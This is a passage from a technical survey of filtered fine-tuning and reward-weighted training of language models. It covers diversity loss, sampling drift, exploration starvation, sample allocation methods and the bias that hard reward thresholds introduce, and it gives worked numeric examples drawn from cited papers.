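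Standard planning methods need only about log(1/ε) rounds on the same discounted problems. Brun and Sun see the slowness as partly an advantage, since the policy changes gradually and keeps trying several actions. But both proofs assume exact success rates and a policy that can represent any distribution. With a neural network, Štrupl and colleagues expect that convergence to a local optimum is the most anyone could prove.

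### Equally good outputs keep their proportions

The k-round formula also shows what happens to two actions relative to each other:

πₖ(a)/πₖ(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) · (s(a)/s(b))ᵏ.

If two outputs succeed equally often, the ratio of their success rates is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Suppose a model passes half the time on a prompt and gives one correct proof with probability 0.20 and another with probability 0.02. One exact round over whole outputs doubles these to 0.40 and 0.04, so the common proof is still ten times as likely as the rare one. More rounds change nothing, because both proofs always pass.

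Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove an equivalent result for KL-penalized training when the developer knows every correct output. They call it "reinforcement bias", because the common proof gains more probability in absolute terms, and say it reduces diversity. But they measure the diversity of correct solutions by how unevenly the probability is divided among them, and multiplying all the probabilities by the same number doesn't change that measure. Loss of variety among equally good outputs must therefore have another cause.

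A slight difference in success rates is one possible cause of the narrowing. Suppose two methods start with equal probability and succeed 60% and 55% of the time. After ten rounds of filtering, the better one is 2.4 times as likely as the other and has 70% of their combined probability. Repeated filtering amplifies the difference even though a developer might regard the methods as equally good.

Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and simulated users chose 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes, as expected. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward was not meant to favour any class, but the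 classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew increasingly uneven.

Mixing in real photographs kept the classes nearly balanced. Ferbach and colleagues gave the real images two thirds of the training weight, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. They also proved a limit on how far a model trained on such a mixture can drift from the reference data. With these weights and users choosing between two images, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many rounds follow. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to users whose tastes change in response to what the model shows them. Diversity can collapse in that setting too, and reference data again has a stabilizing effect.

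### Drift from finite samples

Variety can disappear even if the success rates are equal, because each round trains on a finite number of samples. Suppose a model has two perfect solutions to a prompt and gives each half the time. If four samples pass the filter, the chance of an even split is 37.5%. In 12.5% of cases all four samples contain the same solution, and a model that refits them perfectly will never produce the other one again.

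*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that simple resampling of this kind is identical to the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model of how gene variants spread by chance in a small population. A solution's expected share stays the same from one round to the next, but random deviations accumulate because each round samples from the already skewed result of the last. A solution with share q is missing from M kept samples with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. For a 10% share, this is 66% with four samples and almost zero with a hundred.

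The expected loss of variety has a simple formula. Let H be the probability that two independent outputs differ. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the result from population genetics to models that retrain on n samples of their own output:

E[Hₜ] = H₀ · (1 − 1/n)ᵗ,

where t is the number of rounds. Filtered fine-tuning follows the same formula if every output in question passes.

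| Samples kept per round | Expected variety after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| 10 | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 95% |

RAFT keeps one response per prompt, so a perfect refit would leave each prompt with a single answer after one round. ReST-EM keeps at most ten responses per prompt, and keeping ten each round would preserve 73% of the starting variety after three rounds.

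These figures apply to a model that learns every prompt separately. A real network shares what it learns across prompts, so the relevant n depends on the kind of variety. A preference for algebra over trial and error is learned from samples across thousands of problems and should hardly drift. An unusual solution that works for only one problem depends on the few samples kept for that problem. Drift should therefore remove particular solutions long before it removes general methods.

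Networks also copy imperfectly. Gilestro repeatedly retrained several small networks on their own output. Those that generated sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, though some of what they kept was spurious. An image autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, overproduced its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted. Trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, it fell from thirty modes to one within fifteen generations. When about 10% of the training data was real, it kept all thirty.

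Variety depends on the number of outside samples rather than their share of the data. Gilestro shows that if m fresh real samples join a much larger number of model samples each round, variety settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the real data's level. One sample per round preserves two thirds of it, and ten preserve 95%. With four model samples per round, one fresh outside sample would preserve 62%, while without it variety would eventually fall to zero. The samples have to be fresh because adding the same human solution every round would protect that solution but not the others.

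Keeping some of the old data also slows drift. If four new samples replace only half of the training weight each round, and the other half keeps the previous proportions, 72% of the variety survives five rounds, compared with 24% when the new samples replace all of it. These figures follow from the variance that Riis derives.

Retraining a model on its own output causes drift, and filtering that output adds selection. Riis separated the two effects using a simple model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction that predicted each word from the two before it. After repeated retraining on unfiltered output, rare word sequences disappeared and the text became more generic. Filtering out continuations that led to dead ends let the model keep using full two-word contexts for longer, but made the text more repetitive.

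### Pass@k after fine-tuning

Researchers often use pass@k to detect a loss of variety, but it measures variety only indirectly. On a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the pass rate, not on how much the correct attempts differ. Exact rounds never lower the pass rate on a training prompt, so they never lower pass@k there for any k. If average pass@k falls while pass@1 rises, the model must have improved on some prompts and become worse on others.

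Losing a method can have this effect. If each of two methods solves a different half of the problems, a model that picks between them at random solves nearly every problem within eight attempts. If it then uses only one method, pass@1 stays at 50%, but extra attempts no longer help. The loss matters on problems that only the lost method can solve, and the model may have stopped using that method while training on different problems.

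Such falls occur within a single fine-tuning run. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that when a model trains on GSM8K solutions, pass@1 keeps improving while pass@k soon begins to fall. The dataset is fixed, so drift over repeated rounds cannot explain this. The paper's remedy is to average the model's weights from different points in training. It also cites similar falls when models train on their own outputs.

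Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace the fall to choices that the training data does not explain. They trained two small models to find a path through a graph. When the training solutions ran from the start to the target, each began with a choice between branches that looked equally promising. Writing the same solutions backwards from the target removed that choice. With backward solutions, pass@k quickly became nearly perfect and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell. By the end, the models gave their chosen branch a high probability even when it was wrong.

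A second experiment used GSM8K problems with solutions half in ordinary language and half in Python code. When each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, pass@k at large k again rose and then fell sharply, but when each problem appeared with both kinds, it fell only slightly. The overall mixture was the same, so the difference came from how Nguyen and colleagues distributed the two kinds of solution across problems.

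This is consistent with mode covering. The loss rewards a model for covering every solution in the data for a given prompt, and if there is only one, that means giving it every time. The model can do this by memorizing which kind of solution goes with which problem. On a new problem, it then chooses a method just as confidently, based on features unrelated to which method will work. This suggests that filtered fine-tuning should keep several different solutions per prompt, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does when it selects solutions with distinct equations.

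The data seems to matter more here than the order of the KL divergence. Nguyen and colleagues also trained models on the graph task by reinforcement learning with a checker, and coverage again shrank only in the forward version of the task. The abandoned routes were not completely gone, since forcing more variety in the first tokens of an answer recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining.

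Changes to the loss can reduce or worsen the narrowing. In *PriFT* (2026), a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with DFT, which weights tokens by their current probability, did well with few attempts, but extra attempts stopped helping sooner than with other methods. Taking the token weights from the original pretrained model instead kept pass@k strong from one attempt to 64.

Gai and colleagues push in the opposite direction by giving correct answers a larger bonus the less likely they are. They subtract γ · log π₀ from the reward of each correct output, where γ sets the strength of the bonus. With a KL coefficient of β, the best policy then gives correct outputs probabilities proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 − γ/β. If γ is half of β, a correct solution that was ten times as likely as another becomes only about three times as likely. Keeping one copy of each distinct sampled solution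 is a cruder way to do this, since it weights them all equally.

Adding the bonus to GRPO improved both pass@1 and pass@k, by up to 6.7% on AIME 2024. The bonus works partly because it applies only to correct answers. When Gai and colleagues rewarded unlikely answers whether or not they were correct, results improved on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, but got worse on MATH-500, whose problems have fewer solutions.

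Fine-tuning can also widen a model's range. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two responses to the same prompt match in a model and in the human data it trains on. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do. On three large public-opinion surveys, three of their four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and after enough fine-tuning all four came close to 1. For human solutions to programming tasks, they measured how similar the programs were. Those ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides, so the same training made some models more varied and others less.

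Their analysis connects this result with drift by splitting the expected excess of coincidences into three terms. The first is the variance between repeated fits, which always makes outputs coincide more. For a perfect refit to n samples, this variance equals H/n, exactly the loss per round in the drift formula. The second is the squared bias of the average fit, which has the same effect. The third depends on whether the bias favours outputs that are already common, and it can be negative. A network that spreads probability onto unseen outputs can therefore end up more varied than its training data, as some of Gilestro's did.

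Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the probability of a coincidence differs between target and model by at most the square root of KL(target‖model), so a model within 0.02 nats of a perfect fit is off by at most 0.14. The target in their experiments was the range of answers that many different people gave. In filtered fine-tuning, the target is the part of the model's own output that passed the filter, so if the model repeats one solution far more often than people would, even a perfect fit will preserve the imbalance.

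## Sampling: why rare and hard successes are lost

Even a perfect fit can only reproduce what the batch contains. An output the model never sampled has no weight in the loss, so training does not raise its probability, however good it would have been. Good outputs that are too rare to be sampled therefore stay rare, a problem called exploration starvation.

A mild version of the problem exists even in the exact theory. Brun and Sun's convergence theorem guarantees only the best policy among the actions that the starting policy already takes. If the starting policy has no chance of reward from some state, the theorem applies only after that state is removed from the problem, and behaviour there never improves. A language model gives every token some probability, so in theory it can produce any output, but many outputs are too unlikely to appear in a finite batch.

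### What a finite batch misses

In the three-strategy model, an exact round raises the probability of strategy C from 2% to 3.6%. But a developer who draws 16 samples will see no C in 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of batches. With 64 samples the figure is 27%. C never fails, so the filter would keep any sample of it that was drawn. If the model fits the kept samples perfectly after a batch with no C, C's probability becomes zero and no later round can bring it back. The success rate can then never exceed 60%, the rate of strategy B, whereas exact rounds would take it towards 100%.

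| Samples in the round | Batches without C | C's average share after a perfect refit, when C appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72% | 13% |
| 64 | 27% | 5.0% |
| 149 | 5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 3.6% |

Averaged over all batches, C's new share is still 3.6%, because the batches that contain C over-represent it. But a developer who trains only one model may draw a batch without C.

C can still be lost after it has been found once. A 64-sample round leaves about 35 successes, so a single C makes up 2.9% of them, and the next 64 samples will miss it 16% of the time. Over many rounds of this size, the chance of losing C permanently is roughly 40%.

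As with drift, the problem is milder in real networks because training on one prompt also affects others. If C is a general technique that the model uses in 2% of its attempts on 1,000 similar prompts, 16 samples per prompt will contain about 320 uses of it. Training on those can make C more likely even on prompts where no sample used it.

Generalization can even supply successes on problems harder than any in the training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models trained to add numbers of up to ten digits could already solve eleven-digit sums, and some models did so with over 98% accuracy. Their answers became training data for the longer sums. In an experiment that did not filter out wrong answers, models below 98% accuracy got worse at both eleven- and twelve-digit addition as the amount of self-generated data grew.

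### Prompts with few successes or none

If every sample for a prompt fails, the prompt drops out of training. This happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ for a pass rate of p and n samples, which is 81% for a pass rate of 0.05 and four samples. *Aryabhata* (2025) sampled four solutions per question to train a model for the mathematics part of India's engineering entrance exam. For 31,470 questions none was correct, so it left those questions out of fine-tuning and used them only for reinforcement learning.

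Four failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a dataset built by rejection sampling from the MATH training problems. The hardest level was the largest group in the original set, but more than half of its problems had no solution in the new one, and it supplied only 10.5% of the samples. Yet with enough attempts, the models tested could reach a correct answer on over 99% of a 500-problem test set. A larger sampling budget would probably have found most of the missing solutions.

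Repeated rounds make the imbalance worse. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds of filtered fine-tuning on 7,980 mathematics problems with images. The problems were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the self-generated data and the hardest was nearly absent. Over the rounds, problems that the model always solved took up a growing share of the data, while those it solved one time in four almost disappeared.

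The solutions to hard problems also became shorter, falling by 56.5% to an average of 136 tokens, so that by the fifth round the hardest problems had the shortest solutions. Drawing more samples helped only at first. After the first round, a model trained with 16 samples per problem scored 3.89 points higher than one trained with four, but after the fifth it scored 0.39 points lower.

### When sampling is provably enough

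How many samples would be enough? Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, answer this for an idealized learner. Their **coverage condition** is that, on every prompt x, the sampling policy gives the ideal model's output y* a probability of at least 1/κ:

π₀(y*|x) ≥ 1/κ.

The learner draws κ · log(4nκ/δ) outputs for each of n prompts, where δ is the acceptable risk of failure. It removes duplicates, wrong answers and outputs with probability below 1/κ, then picks a model whose answers are most often among the remaining outputs. To reach an error rate of at most ε, it needs on the order of d/ε prompts and dκ/ε samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the class of candidate models.

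Poor coverage therefore increases the computation needed much more than the number of prompts needed, because the number of samples grows in proportion to κ, while the number of prompts grows only with its logarithm. With 1,000 prompts, κ = 50 and a 5% risk of failure, the recipe needs 760 samples per prompt. Finding C with 95% probability on one prompt would take only 149 samples, but the recipe needs more because its guarantee has to hold for all the prompts at once.

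The proof assumes that each prompt has one right answer and that some deterministic model in the class always gives it. The coverage condition is also very strict for long outputs, since it concerns one particular chain of reasoning. A single 500-token solution can have a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰ even if the model solves the problem half the time with differently worded solutions. For real models, the pass rate p is a better guide to how many samples are needed, since a first success takes 1/p attempts on average.

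Rajaraman and colleagues also show how to use fewer samples. Their "autocurriculum" trains a series of models, each on prompts that the earlier ones tend to get wrong, and takes the models' most common answer. Each model needs only 75% accuracy on its own prompts, so it can train on a small set. This reduces the total number of samples from about dκ/ε to dκ + d/ε. For κ = 50 and ε = 0.01, that is 150d instead of 5,000d, ignoring constants and logarithms.

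This changes how much each prompt counts in the weighted objective, but not the filter. It doesn't help with prompts that π₀ fails to cover. Rajaraman and colleagues leave to a second paper the question of whether training on easier problems can enable the model to solve those prompts.

### Moving samples to where successes are scarce

Yao and colleagues average within each prompt, so a hard prompt counts as much as an easy one. But with a fixed sampling budget, a hard prompt's average comes from very few samples and is noisy. Their method, GVM-RAFT (GVM stands for gradient variance minimization), shifts the sampling budget to reduce that noise.

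For a prompt with pass rate pᵢ and nᵢ samples, the contribution to the variance of the gradient is at most

Gᵢ² / (pᵢ nᵢ),

where Gᵢ measures the typical size of the gradient from a kept response. One more sample reduces this by about Gᵢ²/(pᵢnᵢ²). In the best allocation that saving is equal for all prompts, since otherwise moving a sample from one prompt to another would help. So nᵢ should be proportional to Gᵢ/√pᵢ.

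Taken literally, this rule would spend ever more on hopeless prompts, including those with a mistake in the answer key. Yao and colleagues therefore use

nᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / √(pᵢ + 0.001/pᵢ),

which peaks at a pass rate of about 3% and then falls. The table gives the number of samples relative to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, if all gradients are the same size.

| Pass rate | Simple rule | GVM-RAFT |
|---|---|---|
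| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.03 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 0.9 |

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method reached an average accuracy of 39.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for RAFT++. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the two methods' final accuracy was almost the same (49.06% and 49.13%). On the smaller model, the method needed a quarter to half as many update steps as RAFT++, but this count leaves out the extra samples it draws to estimate pass rates.

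GVM-RAFT makes better use of prompts with a few successes, but it can abandon solvable prompts because of unlucky early samples. If the first few samples for a prompt all fail, the estimated pass rate is zero and the formula assigns the prompt no further samples. With eight estimation samples, this happens to 66% of prompts with a true pass rate of 0.05, and with 32 samples to 19%.

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the opposite and samples more solutions for a problem when earlier attempts have failed. It tries every problem twice, gives the unsolved ones ten more attempts, and gives those still unsolved another hundred. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 gets 65 attempts on average and is solved at least once 99.7% of the time. It yields about 3.3 correct solutions on average, compared with 1.9 for a problem with a pass rate of 0.9, so training on the pooled solutions would give the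 harder problem more weight, reversing the usual bias.

### Quotas for each prompt

Quotas are simpler because they rearrange samples a developer already has. Guo and colleagues compared two quotas with two ways of drawing more samples. The scores are Qwen2-VL-7B's averages over three visual mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, with eight initial samples per problem.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) |
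|---|---|
| Ordinary filtered fine-tuning | 40.98 |
| Keep at most four correct solutions per problem | 41.78 |
| Repeat correct solutions until each solved problem has eight | 42.78 |
| Draw one more sample for every failure | 42.47 |
| Restart from intermediate steps of correct solutions | 42.33 |

Repeating solutions did best, even though it adds no new information. It gives every solved problem equal weight, which moves the objective from average success towards average log success. A cap only partly equalizes the weights.

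Drawing one more sample per failure only partly evens out the weights. The average number of kept solutions for a prompt with pass rate p rises from 8p to 8p(2 − p), so the ratio between prompts with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.05 falls from 18 to about 10. The extra samples also keep some prompts from dropping out, since the chance of finding no solution at a pass rate of 0.05 falls from 66% to 44%. The other three methods can't do this because they all start from a correct solution.

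### Sampling different approaches

All these methods still sample from the model's usual distribution, so finding a rare approach takes many samples. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, change the distribution by asking the model to plan several approaches to a problem before solving it. In their method GROOT, the model builds a tree of decisions and picks distinct paths through it. In Verbalized Sampling, which they adapt from earlier work, the model lists approaches with estimated probabilities. Each approach then goes into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction. The training example pairs the original problem with the resulting solution, without the instruction.

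The three-strategy model shows why this could help so much. Suppose the planning step makes the model use A, B and C equally often. Then 48% of the kept samples use C, and a model fitted exactly to them succeeds 77% of the time, compared with 56% after an ordinary round. Only 0.2% of sixteen-sample batches would miss C.

The new sampling distribution replaces π₀ in the weighted objective, so the fit approaches that distribution's successes instead of π₀'s. Importance weights could correct for this, but they would bring C back down to 3.6% and undo most of the benefit. Without them, the usual guarantee of doing at least as well as π₀ no longer holds, because the lower bound now equals the true objective at the planning distribution rather than at π₀. A planner that favoured bad approaches could make the model worse.

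Gurung and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, ordinary sampling solved 42 of 1,833 such training problems, and GROOT solved 155. They then trained the model on the results and measured pass@k on difficult problems from two other benchmarks.

| Training data | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
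| None | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 per problem | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, 64 per problem | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| Same, at temperature 1.5 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| GROOT, 4 per problem | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 per problem | 1.8 | 17.5 |
| GROOT, incorrect solutions only | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling, incorrect solutions only | 1.1 | 14.8 |

Neither sixteen times as many ordinary samples nor a much larger teacher made up for the lack of variety. With a longer output limit, training on correct solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model gave a pass@64 of 13.4%, while training on the small model's own GROOT solutions gave 20.1%. After reinforcement learning, the GROOT model was still ahead, with a pass@64 of 18.0% compared with 10.9% for the model trained on four ordinary samples. A second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, reached similar final results from the different starting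 points, but it got there faster from the diverse ones.

The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. The sample budgets leave out the extra planning call for each problem, and the test problems are ones that the original model almost always failed, which favours any model that behaves differently from it. But Gurung and colleagues also found gains on problems that the benchmarks themselves grade as medium or hard, though not on the very hardest.

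The improvement from training on incorrect solutions is hard to explain with the theory of reward-weighted regression. This training gives failures a weight of 1 and successes a weight of 0, so the bound on expected reward gives no reason to expect improvement. Presumably a program that fails its tests can still demonstrate a sensible approach, which the model then carries out correctly on another problem.

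### Stopping once an output is likely enough

Rare methods can disappear even when samples are unlimited. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats reasoning as a walk through a graph in which some steps are common and others very unlikely. A common path solves most versions of a question, but a few versions require a rare path, and the model can't tell the versions apart. The common path therefore has a higher average success rate, and repeated training multiplies its advantage until the rare path is almost gone.

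Bu and colleagues prove this for several algorithms, including RAFT and REINFORCE. In their formula for RAFT, the sampling distribution changes with the model inside each gradient step, which doesn't happen in real filtered fine-tuning. But the REINFORCE result also covers filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step.

In their simulation, the starting model took a valid common path in 21.7% of attempts and a valid rare path in 8.1%. After RAFT, the figures were 95.2% and 2.3%. Discarding sampled paths that were already likely enough raised the share of rare paths to 17.4%, but 33% of attempts were invalid, compared with 2.5% under RAFT. A model that could recognize which version of a question it faced would not face this trade-off.

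*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for language models, but compares the loss on each training sequence with that sequence's own loss before fine-tuning. At each step, it skips the fraction of the batch whose loss has fallen the most and trains on the rest. A sequence's weight in the objective thus drops to zero once the model has learned it well enough relative to the others.

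Their theoretical version stops training on an output y when

π(y|x) ≥ β · π₀(y|x),

for some constant β. The target in their analysis is the success-conditioned policy π₊, so setting β to 1/p would stop each output exactly where an exact round would put it.

Suppose a model passes half the time, using two solutions with probability 25% each, and three of the four kept samples contain one solution while the fourth contains the other. A plain refit gives the solutions probabilities of 75% and 25%. With β = 2, training stops raising a solution's probability once it reaches 50%, which is what an exact round would give each solution. If all four samples contained the same solution, training would still stop raising its probability at 50%. The other half of the probability would be left unassigned, so the missing solution could survive.

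Malladi and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of β, this rule covers π₊ at least as well as plain fine-tuning or any fixed probability threshold. They measure coverage by how much of the target's probability falls on outputs that the model makes much too unlikely. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the best β, and the practical algorithm replaces β with a setting for the fraction of each batch to skip.

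TailSFT was tested on OLMo-3 7B, fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. It improved pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, while pass@1 rose in some and fell in others. The largest gain was on a test of predicting a program's output, where pass@16 rose from 24.2% to 41.0%. On AIME problems, it rose from 15.2% to 18.3%.

The wider coverage helped in later reinforcement learning. In all five comparisons, GRPO reached a higher pass@1 when it started from the TailSFT model, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, one TailSFT model started 1.7 points behind its plainly fine-tuned counterpart and finished 3.9 points ahead.

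Developers can estimate beforehand whether TailSFT will help by comparing the base model with an ordinary fine-tuned one. They add up the estimated losses and gains in pass@16 on problems that the base model sometimes solves in 16 attempts. In the 11 settings where ordinary fine-tuning had lost more than it gained, TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems in ten and left it essentially unchanged in the other. All these experiments used ready-made training solutions, so it is still unknown how much TailSFT would preserve over repeated rounds of training on a model's own filtered samples.

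## Hard thresholds: when the filter rewards luck

A filter with a threshold turns a graded score into a decision to keep or discard a sample. It treats all samples above the threshold the same and ignores those below it. If scores depend partly on luck, training on the kept samples can make the model worse, even with unlimited samples and an exact fit.

Suppose a model chooses between two actions with equal probability. The safe action always earns 0.7. The gamble earns 1.0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.4. The table shows the result of one exact round.

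| Training data | Safe action | Gamble | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Rewards above 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Rewards above 0.5 | 71% | 29% | 0.61 |
| All samples, weighted by reward | 64% | 36% | 0.59 |

With a threshold of 0.9, only winning gambles pass the filter, so the fitted model gambles every time and gets nothing in 60% of its attempts. The safe action's probability is zero, so later rounds can't recover it. Weighting by reward instead multiplies the odds of the safe action by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 in every round, and after five rounds the model chooses it 94% of the time.

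Keeping a top fraction of the samples carries the same risk. Winning gambles make up 20% of the samples, so keeping the top 20% or less leaves only winning gambles. With best-of-n selection, the harm appears more gradually as n increases. Training on the better of two samples raises the average reward slightly, to 0.57, but training on the best of four lowers it to 0.52 and on the best of eight to 0.45.

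A threshold is an extreme case of the distortion in Štrupl and colleagues' example, where raising 3 to the power of the reward favoured the worse action.

### When a proxy beats the true reward

A threshold of 0.5 did better than weighting by the reward itself, so thresholds are not always harmful. Russo gives an exact formula for when they help. Let s(a) be the average true reward of action a, and t(a) the probability that a sample using it passes the filter. An exact round multiplies each action's probability by t(a) and rescales, so the true reward changes by

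gain = Cov(s, t) / (average of t),

where the covariance and the average are over the old policy's actions. Weighting by the true reward replaces t with s, which gives the familiar variance of s divided by its average. Dividing one gain by the other leaves

(gain with the filter) / (gain with reward weights) = √(Ĩ / I) × Corr(s, t).

I is the action-influence of the true reward, which is the reward's standard deviation across actions divided by its average, all squared. Ĩ is the same quantity for the filter's pass rates. A filter therefore does better than reward weights if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them in roughly the right order. For longer sequences, the formula applies at each step to the gain from changing that step alone.

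In the two-action example, √I is 0.27 and the gain from reward weights is 0.041. A threshold of 0.5 gives the actions pass rates of 1 and 0.4, so √Ĩ is 0.43 and the correlation is +1. The gain is then 1.57 times as large as with reward weights. A threshold of 0.9 gives pass rates of 0 and 0.4, which raises √Ĩ to 1 but makes the correlation −1. The result is a loss 3.67 times the size of the gain from reward weights.

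With the threshold at 0.9, the filter's pass rate doubles from 20% to 40% while the true reward falls, so tracking the pass rate would not reveal the problem. Russo's chi-squared diagnostic, which predicts improvement from how far the policy moved, would also show a large gain, because it measures improvement by the filter's own criterion.

Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 levers that a policy pulls equally often. One lever's rewards stay close to their average of 0.9. The other 99 levers average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly near 0 or 1. Russo varies how extreme these rewards are from lever to lever, but the effect is easy to calculate if all 99 levers share one intermediate distribution, a beta with both parameters at 0.5.

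| Training data | Good lever's new share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| All samples, weighted by reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Rewards above 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Rewards above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Rewards above 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| Rewards above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works best of these because the good lever clears it 92% of the time and the others only 30%. Above roughly 0.97, the volatile levers pass more often than the good one, and training makes the policy worse. The damage looks small only because the policy rarely pulled the good lever before training.

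The best threshold depends on each action's reward distribution, which a developer usually doesn't know. Raising the threshold each round to keep improving can turn a helpful filter into a harmful one.

### Keeping samples in proportion to their reward

Random labelling, Russo's method for graded scores, avoids the bias of a fixed threshold by keeping each sample with probability equal to its reward. Out of 1,000 attempts in the two-action example, it keeps about 350 of the 500 safe ones and all 200 winning gambles. The safe action's share is 350/550, or 64%, the same as with reward weights.

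One way to do this is to draw a new threshold for every sample, uniformly between 0 and 1, and keep the sample if its reward is higher. A sample with a reward of 0.7 is then kept with probability 0.7. A fixed threshold goes wrong because it accounts only for how often an action's reward exceeds one level, whereas the average reward depends on how often it exceeds each level between 0 and 1.

The random filter lets developers use a fine-tuning program that doesn't support weights, but it adds noise. The noise hardly matters when there are many samples, but with only four per prompt, the filter may discard the only good one by chance, so direct weighting is safer.

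### The criticism of return-conditioned policies

Researchers first studied this problem in a related method, return-conditioned policies, of which the Decision Transformer is the best known. These policies train on every attempt, with the total reward (the return) as an extra input. The user then sets that input to a high value. Three papers from 2022 showed that such policies can fail, for somewhat different reasons in each paper.

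*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three equally likely actions. One always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. A policy asked for a return of 1 imitates all the attempts that earned exactly 1, a third of which were lucky gambles on the second action. Its average return is −0.17, although the first action would have earned 1 every time. The losing gambles are missing from the examples it imitates, so the size of the losses has no effect on what it learns.

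*You Can't Count on Luck* proved that a policy can reliably deliver the outcome it is asked for only if knowing that outcome would reveal nothing about the environment's random events. Returns usually don't meet this condition, since a high return is evidence of good luck. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the return-conditioned policy won at most 57% of games, and it did about as well with 5% of the data as with all five million frames.

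ESPER addresses this problem by averaging returns before conditioning the policy on them. A neural network groups attempts by behaviour, and an adversarial loss penalizes it if the groups carry information about random events. ESPER then labels each attempt with its group's average return. The same kind of policy, trained with these labels, won 81% of games.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, measured the damage. Suppose a task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, each step departs from its usual result with probability at most ε, and the old policy achieves the requested return with probability at least α. They proved that the new policy falls short of the request by at most

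ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

The 1/α term appears because luck can account for a larger share of the cases when the requested return is rare. If the old policy achieves a return once in a thousand attempts, even a small amount of randomness could explain every time it does so.

In one example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a policy chooses between a good action that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a bad one that succeeds with probability 0.1. It chooses the good action 10% of the time, so the two actions are equally common among successful attempts, and conditioning on success gives a policy that succeeds half the time. They count this as a failure because the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, but the old policy succeeded only 18% of the time, and two more exact rounds of filtering would bring the rate to 82% and then 89%.

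Brun and Sun's convergence theorem covers this case because it allows random environments and graded rewards, provided the update weights each action by its expected reward. Randomness alone therefore slows progress without sending it in the wrong direction. Lasting harm comes from conditioning on something other than the true objective.

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate problem in methods that learn several tasks at once. These methods relabel every attempt with the outcome it reached, so if a robot aims for one shelf and hits another, the attempt becomes an example of reaching the second shelf. The policy for each task then learns from attempts at all the tasks.

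Suppose action X leads to outcome 1 60% of the time and to outcome 2 otherwise, and action Y does the reverse. A policy that uses X 90% of the time when aiming for outcome 1, and Y 90% of the time when aiming for outcome 2, succeeds 58% of the time. When the attempts are pooled, X and Y are equally common, and X makes up only 60% of the attempts that reached outcome 1. A policy trained on the attempts selected for each outcome therefore succeeds only 52% of the time. In Eysenbach and colleagues' example, the drop was about 13%.

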